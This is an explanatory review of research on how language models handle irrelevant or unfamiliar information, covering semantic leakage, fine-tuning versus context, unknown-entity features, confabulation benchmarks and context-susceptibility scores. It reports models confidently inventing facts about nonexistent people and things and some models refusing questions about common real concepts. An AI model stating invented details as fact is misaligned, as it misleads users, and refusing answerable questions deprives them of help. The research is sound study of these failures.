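GPT-4o may complete the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage, where a word in the prompt influences the answer despite having no real bearing on it. In other completions, someone who likes koalas has eucalyptus leaves as a favourite food, a man named Cedar has a friend who lives in a treehouse, and someone named Ocean has a friend who lives on a houseboat.

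To measure leakage, the researchers ran each of 109 prompts with and without the irrelevant word, then used software that scores similarity of meaning to see which answer was closer to that word. For example, they compared the answers to "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" and "His favorite food is". This prompt scores 1 if the answer to the version with "koalas" is closer to that word, 0 if the other answer is closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score across all prompts, and a model with no leakage would score 50%.

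All 13 models scored above 50% on all three similarity measures, with results from 61.2% to 85.5%. GPT-4o scored 76.9%, 70.4% and 85.0%. A model that never leaks would score 50%, so the share of answers that leak is lower than these scores. If every leaking answer counts as 1 and the rest split evenly between 0 and 1, a Leak-Rate of L means that a fraction 2L − 1 of the answers leak, or about 54% for GPT-4o's 76.9%. Similarity software makes mistakes, so Gonen and colleagues also asked two people to judge the answers without telling them the purpose. Based on their judgements, Llama 3 70B Instruct had a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, below the automatic scores of 71.2–77.3% but still clearly above 50%.

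The instruction-tuned Llama models generally leaked more than the base models, perhaps because instruction tuning rewards specific answers over bland ones. Making models larger doesn't seem to prevent leakage either. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Smilga in which larger models leaked more.

An irrelevant fact about one person can leak into what a model writes about another. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and several small open ones, still leaked, and four of them leaked more than when the sentences were about the same person. Henry's tastes are no evidence of Michael's, so this leakage is hard to explain as the models just guessing what sort of person likes koalas or yellow. The same applies to Ilse's honey, where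 binding the bees to Tomas correctly does not stop them from influencing what a model writes about Ilse.

The same happens with stereotypes. When someone in the text merely walked past a shop associated with women, or encountered something else with that association, the models called that person female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a neutral sentence. Averaged over all the associations tested, having such a thing nearby shifted the models' answers 73% as much as having the person engage with it.

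These prompts are very short and require information the text doesn't contain, so the model has little else to use. A reader might also assume that consecutive sentences are connected, as they would be in a riddle. Leakage is probably a bigger problem when a model drafts a biography, a character or a product description than when a document answers the question, because the model then has to fill gaps and a reader can't easily tell which details it borrowed.

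### A new fact in the context or in the weights

A company that launches a product can train a model on the product's description or put the description in the context each time someone asks about it. The model can usually draw more kinds of inference from the description when it is in the context. This difference applies to adding a few new documents and doesn't mean that weights are a weak source of knowledge in general, since the model's knowledge that beavers have flat tails is also in its weights.

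Onoe and colleagues compared the two methods on entities that appeared after their models' training data ended. They gave each model a one-sentence definition, either through further training (called fine-tuning) or by placing it before the test sentence. One set of tests was multiple choice. For example, after a definition of *Dracula* as a horror serial, the model had to choose how the show makes a viewer feel. The other set used real Wikipedia sentences with a phrase missing. The researchers scored these by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The results below are for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights.

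| Test | No definition | Trained on the definition | Definition in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (accuracy) | 34.1% | 57.7% | 60.0% |
| Wikipedia sentences (perplexity) | 38.8 | 36.8 | 22.5 |
| Wikipedia sentences whose missing phrase is in the definition (perplexity) | 21.1 | 12.1 | 3.2 |

Training looks almost as good as context in the first row, but the definition contained the answer in more than half of those questions. In the second row, where the model had to work out something the definition didn't state, training hardly helped. Training had mostly made the words of the definition more likely, and it also cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about other entities from 34.1% to 18.3%. Putting a random definition in the context made perplexity worse, so the benefit of context came from the right definition, not from having more text.

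In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied which inferences each method supports. They wrote facts about invented people and things, then either finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on these facts or put them in its context.

| Inference | Example | Facts in the context | Facts trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
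| Reversing a description | Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. Who directed that film? | Nearly always right | Nearly always wrong |
| Reversing a comparison | Femp are more dangerous than glon, so glon are less dangerous than femp | Better than training, by a smaller margin | Worse than context |
| Combining two statements | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Much better than training | Somewhat better than guessing |
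| Applying a category's properties to a member about which the text states only its category | Gruds are abmes, and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony | Barely better than training | Poor |

The last row is the closest to a new entity, and context helped least there. But the categories were invented too, so the model had to find their properties elsewhere in a long collection of documents. The weights already contain the properties of a real category such as "TV show", and the results from Onoe and colleagues suggest that a definition in the context is much more useful in that case.

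The failure on reversals also has limits. Trained models reversed a fact more often than chance when it belonged to a larger body of connected facts, possibly because other sentences gave them another way to reach the answer.

After training, a model sometimes fails to retrieve a fact it has learned. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained small models on invented capitals, written as "The capital of X is Y." The models could complete that sentence, but when the prompt was "- Capital of X:" they got 0.0% right. Another group of models was first trained on different countries, with each fact written in five formats. After the same training on the invented capitals, these models got 97.7% right on the "- Capital of X:" prompt, although neither stage of training had included that format.

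The practice taught the models how to respond to a format, not anything about the capitals. Practising on currencies worked almost as well, and even practising on wrong capitals helped a lot. Changing the activations just before an answer could also restore it, which confirms that the fact was already in the weights. Commercial models have seen questions in many formats, so they are unlikely to fail this badly over punctuation. But a test that uses only one wording can still underestimate what a model has learned.

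Models can make some of the other inferences if they reason before answering. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that models trained to reason in writing did better at combining several facts stored in their weights. They also made some progress on reversals, where ordinary fine-tuning failed even with repeated attempts, but models still handled reversals best when the facts were in the context.

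To combine the strengths of both methods, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents in its context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then trained on those as well as the documents. This closed most of the gap and in many cases did better than context alone. It works less well for inferences that nobody wrote out in advance. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, training on added consequences did not carry over to a new body of facts.

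### What training on a new fact does to other answers

A leaked word influences only the answers given while it is in the context. Training can spread a new fact into conversations that have nothing to do with it. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, trained a model on a fanciful text about hurricanes that ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model was more likely to describe sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion. The researchers call this priming, and they measured it in 1,320 separate experiments, each with a different text built around one of 12 keywords. For a keyword k and a set of unrelated prompts T on the same theme, such as colours, the score is

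S = average over T of [P(k | T) after training / P(k | T) before training]

If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.01% to 1% on every prompt, the score is 100. A word can therefore have a high score and still be unlikely, though in some cases the model did start producing it. Priming was much weaker when the prompts were on a different theme, such as countries or jobs.

The researchers could predict priming before training, mainly from the probability the model already assigned to the keyword at its place in the new text. Texts tended to cause priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was above that. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and appeared after just three exposures to a text, spaced 20 training steps apart. When the researchers put the same texts in the context instead of training on them, surprising keywords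 had a much weaker tendency to cause priming.

Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming. One is to rewrite the text so that the surprise comes in stages, for example by describing joy as a warm, vivid red before calling it vermilion. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, which is good evidence that surprise causes priming rather than merely accompanying it. The other is to discard the largest 8% of the changes that training makes to the weights. In PaLM 2 this reduced priming by a median of 96%, and the model still learned the text. They couldn't explain why the second method works.

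Learning new facts can also make a model less accurate on old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model trained on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar facts at first correctly answered 93% of questions about other facts it already knew. As it began to learn the unfamiliar facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the training without the unfamiliar facts, accuracy stayed level, so the drop came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning in general.

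A model may still hold old facts that it seems to have forgotten after fine-tuning. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites research suggesting that such forgetting often reflects a change in how the model responds, not a loss of the underlying ability. It also cites a comparison in which retrieving documents and adding them to the context worked better than training on them. Retrieval leaves the original weights unchanged, but the model has to read the documents again for every question, so Onoe and colleagues did not consider it a full solution for a model that must keep up with many new entities.

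## Recognising unknown names, and confabulating about them

A model with the sentences about Ilse Varnholt in its context can answer questions about where she works and make sensible guesses about the rest. Without those sentences, the only accurate reply to a question about where she was born is that the model doesn't have this information. Some models reply that way, while others name a town. Which reply a model gives depends partly on whether its activations distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones, and partly on what it learned in training to do with that distinction.

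### Features for known and unknown names

The individual numbers in a model's activations rarely mean anything to a person. Researchers can make the activations easier to interpret with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rebuild the list of numbers at each token from a few fixed patterns, or features. For a list of activations x, the autoencoder finds

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

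Each d is the direction of one feature, which is the same for every text. Each a is the strength of that feature at this token, and b is a constant. An autoencoder has many thousands of features, but it is called "sparse" because training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. Training doesn't specify what the features should represent, so researchers work that out afterwards by checking which texts make each feature active. To find out what a feature does, they add some of its direction to x and see how the model's output changes, which they call steering.

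Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders for Gemma 2 to look for features that separate known basketball players, films, cities and songs from ones whose attributes the model got entirely wrong. They scored each feature by

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

and reversed the subtraction to find features for known names. A feature that only picked out obscure songs would be of limited interest, so they ranked features by their worst score across the four types of entity.

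The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, the top feature for known names is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The top feature for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Two of those three contain only ordinary words, so strange spelling can't be the whole explanation. The unknown-name features were also active more often on songs released after the model's knowledge cutoff.

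The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined some of them without any intervention. When they added the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly all of them, whatever the type of entity, and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B responded similarly but less strongly.

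The amounts added were about twice the size of the activations themselves, so these results are better evidence of what the feature can do than of how much it normally does. To test its normal role, the researchers edited the model's weights so that no part of the model could write in the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the model must have been relying on that direction when it refused.

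The attention heads that carry an entity's attributes to the answer attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to a famous name, so the feature seems to suppress fact retrieval as well as encourage refusal.

The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused a distinction the base model already made. The distinction helps a base model predict text, since text about a famous person tends to continue differently from text about a stranger.

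### Two defaults

A model could refuse questions about unfamiliar names in two ways. It could answer by default and decline when it detects an unknown name, or decline by default and answer when it detects a known one.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the second arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For any question, the model by default activates a pathway that leads it to say it has too little information. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this pathway, and the model answers "basketball". If it is about the unknown Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the pathway and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model fairly consistently said that Batkin plays chess.

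This account also explains why half-familiar names are risky. If a model recognises a name but has stored little else about the person, the known-entity features can still suppress the refusal, so the model answers anyway. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by a lesser-known AI researcher, but credited the famous researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known image recognition paper he did not write. Weakening the known-entity features enough made the model decline that question too. A model might therefore be less likely to confabulate about Ilse Varnholt, whose name it does not recognise, than about a regional politician it has seen mentioned a few times.

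Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. Some interventions also failed, such as activating the unknown-name features to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan. The equivalent change in Gemma 2 worked for a question about a famous player.

Small Qwen models seem to have the opposite default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions about well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the model's cutoff. The model got 235 right and 402 wrong, and declined 147. It declined only questions about events after the cutoff, nearly all of which mentioned a year. It declined none of the obscure older questions, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Apparently, Qwen declined in response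 to recent dates rather than gaps in its knowledge.

Kazei also searched the 32,768 features of an autoencoder for Qwen. One feature was active on every refusal and promoted "As", the usual first word of a refusal (from "As of my knowledge cutoff"). No comparable feature marked confabulations. The features most typical of wrong answers concerned topics, phrasing and formatting. In this model, confabulating looks like ordinary answering without the fact, which would make it hard to detect.

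Steering Qwen towards refusal had a limited effect. Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and changed its activations just before the answer began. When the change was nearly as large as the activations, 97% of the answers opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one. In the others, the model wrote an opening such as "As of" and then gave an answer. Forcing it to start with those words, without changing any activations, produced about the same share of refusals. Steering strongly away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all the correct answers intact. So the model had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly, and the steering direction mainly controlled how the reply began.

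Kazei compared how often three small models declined post-cutoff questions that they didn't answer correctly. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of them, Qwen declined about a third, and Gemma 2 2B fell in between, though all three got 30–32% of the full set right. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, and notes that Llama 3's post-training included examples of declining questions the model would otherwise get wrong. This seems likely, but the models come from three developers and differ in many other ways. Most of the questions asked for unfamiliar facts about things the models may have known, so they test unfamiliar names only indirectly.

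### Confabulation and other wrong answers

Kazei uses "confabulation" for any confident wrong answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, because a confident wrong answer doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. For example, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often say two, although they know the ark was Noah's. The paper calls the equivalent error in a model a semantic illusion.

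To tell the errors apart, they repeat a question in other words, with other instructions and with other settings for the randomness of the output. The label depends on what happens across all these attempts:

- If the model is right at least once, the original error was a semantic illusion.
- If it is never right but expresses uncertainty at least once, the label is expressed uncertainty.
- If it does neither, the error was a confabulation.

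About ten rephrasings were enough for stable labels. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, semantic illusions made up 62% of the errors, confabulations 36% and expressed uncertainty 2%. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions stayed about the same. The model could therefore express doubt, if invited to, on most of the questions where it had confabulated. This doesn't show that it would do so reliably, because a single "I don't know" in any attempt was enough to change the label.

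The model never learned Ilse's birthplace, so no rephrasing can recover it, and a confident answer about her can't be a semantic illusion. It is also simpler to judge a single answer without considering what the model might have said under another wording. A model that states an invented birthplace as fact has confabulated. If it says that Ilse works in Porto after reading that Tomas does, it has made a binding error, and if it gives a town she has since left, it has used an outdated fact. Those two errors come from text that a user can check, whereas a confabulated birthplace comes from no source that mentions Ilse.

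### Asking about things that don't exist

Invented concepts are convenient for measuring confabulation because no correct details about them exist. Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench test contains 62,411 of them, none with an exact match in the Dolma corpus. Their software makes technical terms by replacing words in real ones, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, it turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by blending "enteric" and "macromolecule". It names invented events, places and creative works by adding a specific phrase to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner".

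Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six of them on the full set. Another model judged whether each reply abstained, and every reply that didn't counted as a hallucination. Expressing uncertainty, asking for more context and guessing from the parts of the name all counted as abstaining. The judge agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

The six models tested on everything were open ones with 7 to 12 billion weights. On average, they failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was wider in several stronger models, which Jung and Gonen tested on about 1,000 invented terms:

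| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the test, almost always rejected an invented term when asked directly whether it was real, but explained it about four times in ten when asked what it meant. It accepted 9.0% of invented events, places and works when asked directly, and explained 30.8% when asked about them as if they were real. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, explained slightly fewer of the terms (37.0%) and far fewer of the events, places and works (18.9%).

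Jung and Gonen attribute the gap to presupposition. "What does X mean?" assumes that X exists, so a model that accepts the question has to supply a meaning. But "When did X originate?" also assumes this, and most models in the table invented far fewer dates than meanings. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date has to be specific, while many different explanations of a term would sound plausible. The names probably contribute too, since the parts of a compound like "levamisole dermatitis" hint at a meaning but not at a date. Some replies counted as hallucinations may therefore have been reasonable interpretations of a name, stated too confidently.

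Larger models were not consistently better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of invented meanings for terms fell from 22.8% at 1.7 billion weights to 8.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. In Llama, the rate rose from 26.4% at 8 billion to 50.9% at 70 billion, although those two models belong to slightly different releases.

Reasoning before answering also had mixed effects. The reasoning models did well on questions about existence and poorly on the others, but more reasoning didn't worsen their results. GPT-OSS 20B explained 54.8% of the invented terms at its low reasoning setting and 41.0% at medium. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Jung and Gonen counted only finished answers, and at medium the model often hit the length limit before finishing.

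Specialist training helped one model and hurt two. MedGemma 4B failed to abstain 47.2% of the time, averaged over four kinds of question about invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral 7B did worse than the general model it came from (76.0% compared with 66.8%), and so did the legal model SaulLM 7B on invented legal terms (89.7% compared with 63.8%). These two may have done worse because training to write fluent medical or legal text makes any term in the field easier to write about, whether or not it exists.

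A model can also do well on this test by declining too often. The three models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so part of their advantage comes from general caution rather than better recognition.

People rarely ask about invented concepts such as entermolecule chemistry, so PhantomBench matters mainly if models treat obscure real things the same way. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept. Rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with rates on rare real concepts (those with at most 15 matches in the corpus) and at 0.31 with rates on common ones. General caution alone would raise both correlations, so the difference between them is good evidence that models treat rare and non-existent things alike. An invented person such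 as Ilse Varnholt can therefore stand in for a real person whom the training data barely mentioned.

Counting abstentions misses some errors, though. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had abstained and found that 17.2% contained false claims about something related. Qwen 3 8B, for example, correctly expressed doubt about the "Delta Air train crash" but then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Models also sometimes answered about a real concept with a similar name without mentioning the switch.

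The tests also left out web search, which chat products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now often use before answering. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps, because a search for an invented term finds nothing. But it helps in this way only if nobody has published a page about the term, and it isn't available in hospitals or other settings that keep a model offline.

### The type of fact requested

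A model asked about an invented person may decline to name her employer but readily supply her country. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a property of the relation (here, employer or country) that would predict whether a model answers. They tested Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on SyntHal, which has 15 types of question, such as who runs a company or which country a landmark is in, with 200 invented subjects for each type.

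The property they propose is linearity. For each relation, they took real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and extracted the model's activations for the subject (s) and the object (o). They then fitted one matrix W and one constant b for the whole relation, so that

ô = W s + b

comes as close as possible to o. To score the fit, they used pairs left out of the fitting and measured how much nearer the formula's output pointed to the right answer than the subject itself did:

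linearity = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated. Landmark and country scored 0.94, star and constellation 0.92, and company and chief executive 0.62.

Models invented answers more often for relations with higher linearity scores. The correlations were between 0.58 and 0.84 in the four models, so linearity accounts for roughly a third to 70% of the variation between relations in how often models invented answers. The correlation was 0.90 for a Mistral model with 24 billion weights and 0.58 for one with 123 billion.

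A possible explanation, from Lu and colleagues, is that if one formula leads from any landmark to its country, that formula will also produce a country for a landmark that doesn't exist. When asked where the invented Tedoso Hall is, a model answered "United States", and it placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius. No general formula leads from a company to its chief executive, so the model has to recall the specific fact and is more likely to recognise that it can't. Even so, one model said that the invented company Dalete Systems was run by "Golan Vekstein", a name it had also made up.

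This is only a correlation across 15 relations, and Lu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations to test their explanation. Relations with few possible answers, such as those whose answer is a country, may be easier to guess. The researchers controlled for simple measures of how concentrated the answers are and still found an effect of linearity, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully separate the two explanations. The prompt also told models to answer with a single short phrase, which left little room to say that a landmark was unfamiliar. This may have raised the overall rate of invention, but it wouldn't by itself explain why relations differ.

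To explain their PhantomBench results, Jung and Gonen suggested that models invent less when the answer has to be specific. That is hard to reconcile with the SyntHal results, in which models readily invented countries. Different prompts and invented subjects could account for the conflict, so it would help to test the same invented names with both kinds of prompt. For Ilse, SyntHal suggests that a model is more likely to make up her country than her father, because the relation between person and father scored only 0.69 for linearity.

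### An invented expert in a conversation

Both benchmarks use standalone questions, whereas *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (Baxi, 2025) introduces an invented expert partway through a conversation. GPT-5.1 prompts the tested model to explain a familiar concept such as natural selection, then to give an example, and then to add a verifiable detail. In the fourth turn, it attributes a view to an invented expert, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance", and prompts the model to evaluate that view. The fifth turn checks whether a model that accepted the expert goes on to invent more about her. Baxi tested nine models, including GPT-5, o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on eight concepts, with reference texts of five different lengths.

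Three other models scored the replies. In about 18% of the conversations, the fourth reply scored below 0.5 for factual accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores varied 2.5 times as much in that turn as in the first, so the invented expert separated the models better than a plain request for an explanation did.

Baxi's ranking of the models is much less useful. It puts o4-mini first and labels GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 "brittle", and Baxi concludes that the ability to reject fabrications strongly predicts overall robustness. But the correlation behind this conclusion is negative, at −0.82. Models that were more accurate about the invented expert got *lower* overall scores. The formula helps to explain why:

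score = (H × C) / (F + 1 − S)

H is how far the reference text can be shortened while the model stays accurate, C and S measure how coherent its replies are, and F measures how accurate it is when its replies are less coherent. F is in the denominator, so a model that is more accurate in its less coherent replies gets a lower score. GPT-5 had H = 1, C = 0.69, F = 0.98 and S = 0.69, which gives a score of 0.53. If its F had been 0.5, its score would have been 0.85. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which models resist invented experts.

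Baxi acknowledges that the fourth turn also has the problem that a model may go along with the premise out of politeness. Someone asked to evaluate Professor Vance's thesis can discuss it without having heard of her, as people do in seminars. A reply that only assesses the argument is much less serious than one that also says where she studied. The fifth turn could separate these two cases, but Baxi reports few results from it.

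### From an internal signal to an honest answer

The features for unknown names may not give a model knowledge of its own limits. In the same study, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B questions of the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", and the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the known-name feature pushed it slightly further towards "yes". The signal that could produce nearly total refusal therefore had only a small influence on what the model said about its own knowledge.

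PhantomBench shows the reverse mismatch. If Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6.3% of the invented terms as real but explained 41.6% of the same terms, it must have explained at least 35% of the terms despite rejecting them when asked directly whether they were real. The model evidently had the information it needed to abstain, but the wording of the question determined whether it used that information.

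Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, more directly separates a model's familiarity signal from its use of that signal. The study covers 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, from famous to obscure, and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka trained probes on the activations of 12 models just before they began to answer. The probes distinguished real names from invented ones in every model family.

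In models with extra training on Polish, the probe's score also rose with how many people read an entity's Wikipedia page, with a correlation of 0.57 for the Polish model Bielik-11B. In one general model, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 after its developers continued its training on Polish text, which is good evidence that the signal reflects exposure to the names. For Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-12B, the correlation was about 0.1. Their probes separated invented names from real ones but hardly distinguished famous people from obscure ones, so they may have partly relied on how Brzezinka built the invented names. The number of tokens can't explain the separation, because Brzezinka matched it between real and invented names.

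Only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without an intervention. Steering it towards unfamiliarity raised its refusals on well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and steering it towards familiarity lowered its refusals on unknown ones from 73% to 0%. Qwen3-14B had a similar familiarity signal but answered anyway, confidently and usually wrongly. Even for the most popular tenth of the real entities, only 16% of its answers were correct.

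Gemma's refusals didn't follow familiarity exactly either. It declined questions about seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those with low familiarity scores. Among unknown and invented athletes, the familiarity score hardly predicted which questions it would decline, but activations in later layers did. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity and the decision to decline are separate, which fits Kazei's finding that equally accurate small models decline at very different rates.

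The same divide appears in a test of how well models recognise little-known people. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes one group of models that often declined and another that wrote a confident biography every time, so a confident biography is no evidence that a model recognises the person.

A model's familiarity with a name is also weak evidence of whether a particular answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is drawing on stored knowledge. When a false answer comes from a strong association learned in training, the model produces it much as it would recall a true fact. The paper wrongly credited to Karpathy is a plausible example, because both he and the paper are strongly associated with deep learning. A detector for unfamiliar names should work better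 on Ilse Varnholt, because the model has no associations with her, though her surname or the word "organ" could still supply some.

Some activations carry information about whether an answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in the chat model Gemma 2B that is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its strength just before an answer separated correct from wrong answers with a score of 73, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, which makes it useful but far from reliable. On one set of questions about popular and obscure entities, Kazei's probes predicted correctness better than the question's wording alone did, by about 4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and about 25 in Llama 3.2 3B. How much a model's activations reveal about its errors evidently varies a lot between models.

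So a model "knows that it doesn't know" only in a limited sense. Some models have a signal that distinguishes unfamiliar names, and in some of those the signal helps cause refusals. But the signal can be present without affecting the answer, or affect it for one wording of a question and not for another.

The interventions described here used small or older models, and outsiders can't repeat them on the leading commercial ones. Developers' own assessments suggest that the problem persists in those models. Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, showing the same gap between internal state and wording. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

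Newer models don't always abstain more often. Anthropic found that, on factual questions without access to documents or search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. The questions were not specifically about invented names, so the rates for those could be quite different. Still, a model that answers more readily when unsure is probably also more likely to make up a birthplace for an invented person such as Ilse Varnholt.

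## Susceptibility to context

Susceptibility is how much a model's answers about an entity change with the context. A model that can't give Ilse Varnholt's birthplace will usually give one once the context states it. A false birthplace for a famous person may change the model's answer much less, because the model already has an answer from training.

### Measuring how far an answer moves

The simplest test is whether a context changes the model's top answer. This misses a lot, because a sentence can cut a model's confidence in an answer from 97% to 55% and leave that answer on top. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore compare the probabilities of all the possible answers. For a context c and a question q about an entity e, the persuasion score is

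ψ(c, q(e)) = sum over answers a of p(a | c, q(e)) · ln [ p(a | c, q(e)) / p(a | q(e)) ]

Here p(a | q(e)) is the model's probability of answer a given only the question, and p(a | c, q(e)) is its probability when the context precedes the question. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is measured in nats and is 0 if the context doesn't change the answer probabilities.

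The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over contexts, weighted by how probable each context is:

χ(q(e)) = sum over contexts c of p(c) · ψ(c, q(e))

Persuasion is a property of a context, while susceptibility is a property of an entity and a question about it. The formal version compares the model's answer distribution in each context with its average across contexts. Susceptibility then equals the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much a context reduces uncertainty about the answer on average.

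Suppose a question has four possible answers, and a sentence in the context supports one of them. The numbers below are invented.

| | Supported answer | Model's original favourite | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person, question only | 0.25 | none | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Invented person, with the sentence | 0.91 | none | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 |
| Famous person, question only | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01 |
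| Famous person, with the sentence | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.01, 0.01 |

For the invented person, the persuasion score is

0.91 · ln(0.91/0.25) + 3 · 0.03 · ln(0.03/0.25) ≈ 0.98 nats

For the famous person, the two unchanged answers contribute nothing, which leaves

0.80 · ln(0.80/0.97) + 0.18 · ln(0.18/0.01) ≈ 0.37 nats

The score does not measure how easily context changes the model's answer, though. If the sentence had completely changed the model's answer about the famous person, raising the probability of the supported answer to 0.97 and lowering that of the old favourite to 0.01, the score would be about 4.4 nats. For the invented person, no context could score more than ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, because the model had no confident answer to change. A famous person gets a low average score only if most contexts fail to change the model's answer.

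The score also ignores which answer the context moves the model toward, so a sentence giving Ilse's birthplace as Bergen would score highly even if it made the model answer Oslo. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, propose a targeted persuasion score, which measures how much closer the context brings the model to a chosen answer. In its simplest form, this is the change in that answer's probability, which is 0.66 for the invented person and 0.17 for the famous one.

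Another form accounts for how close the answers are to each other, so a film rating of 7 counts as closer to 9 than a rating of 3 does. Nguyen and colleagues used this form to test Qwen 2.5 models on nine positive reviews and one negative review of a film. The negative review had more influence at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle. The models' actual ratings did not show this pattern.

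### Familiar and invented entities

Du and colleagues tested Pythia models, which are small and old by current standards, so their results are mainly of historical interest. They took 122 relations, such as a country's official language, from the YAGO database of facts. For each relation, they used 50 real entities and 50 invented by GPT-4, such as a person called Udo König. They also wrote 600 contexts per relation, split equally among plain statements, emphatic statements beginning with words like "Definitely", and denials. The questions were either open or closed (yes or no).

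In the model with 6.9 billion weights, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open queries and 61 of the 122 closed ones. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights. Du and colleagues suggest that where the difference was missing, the model may have known little about the real entities either.

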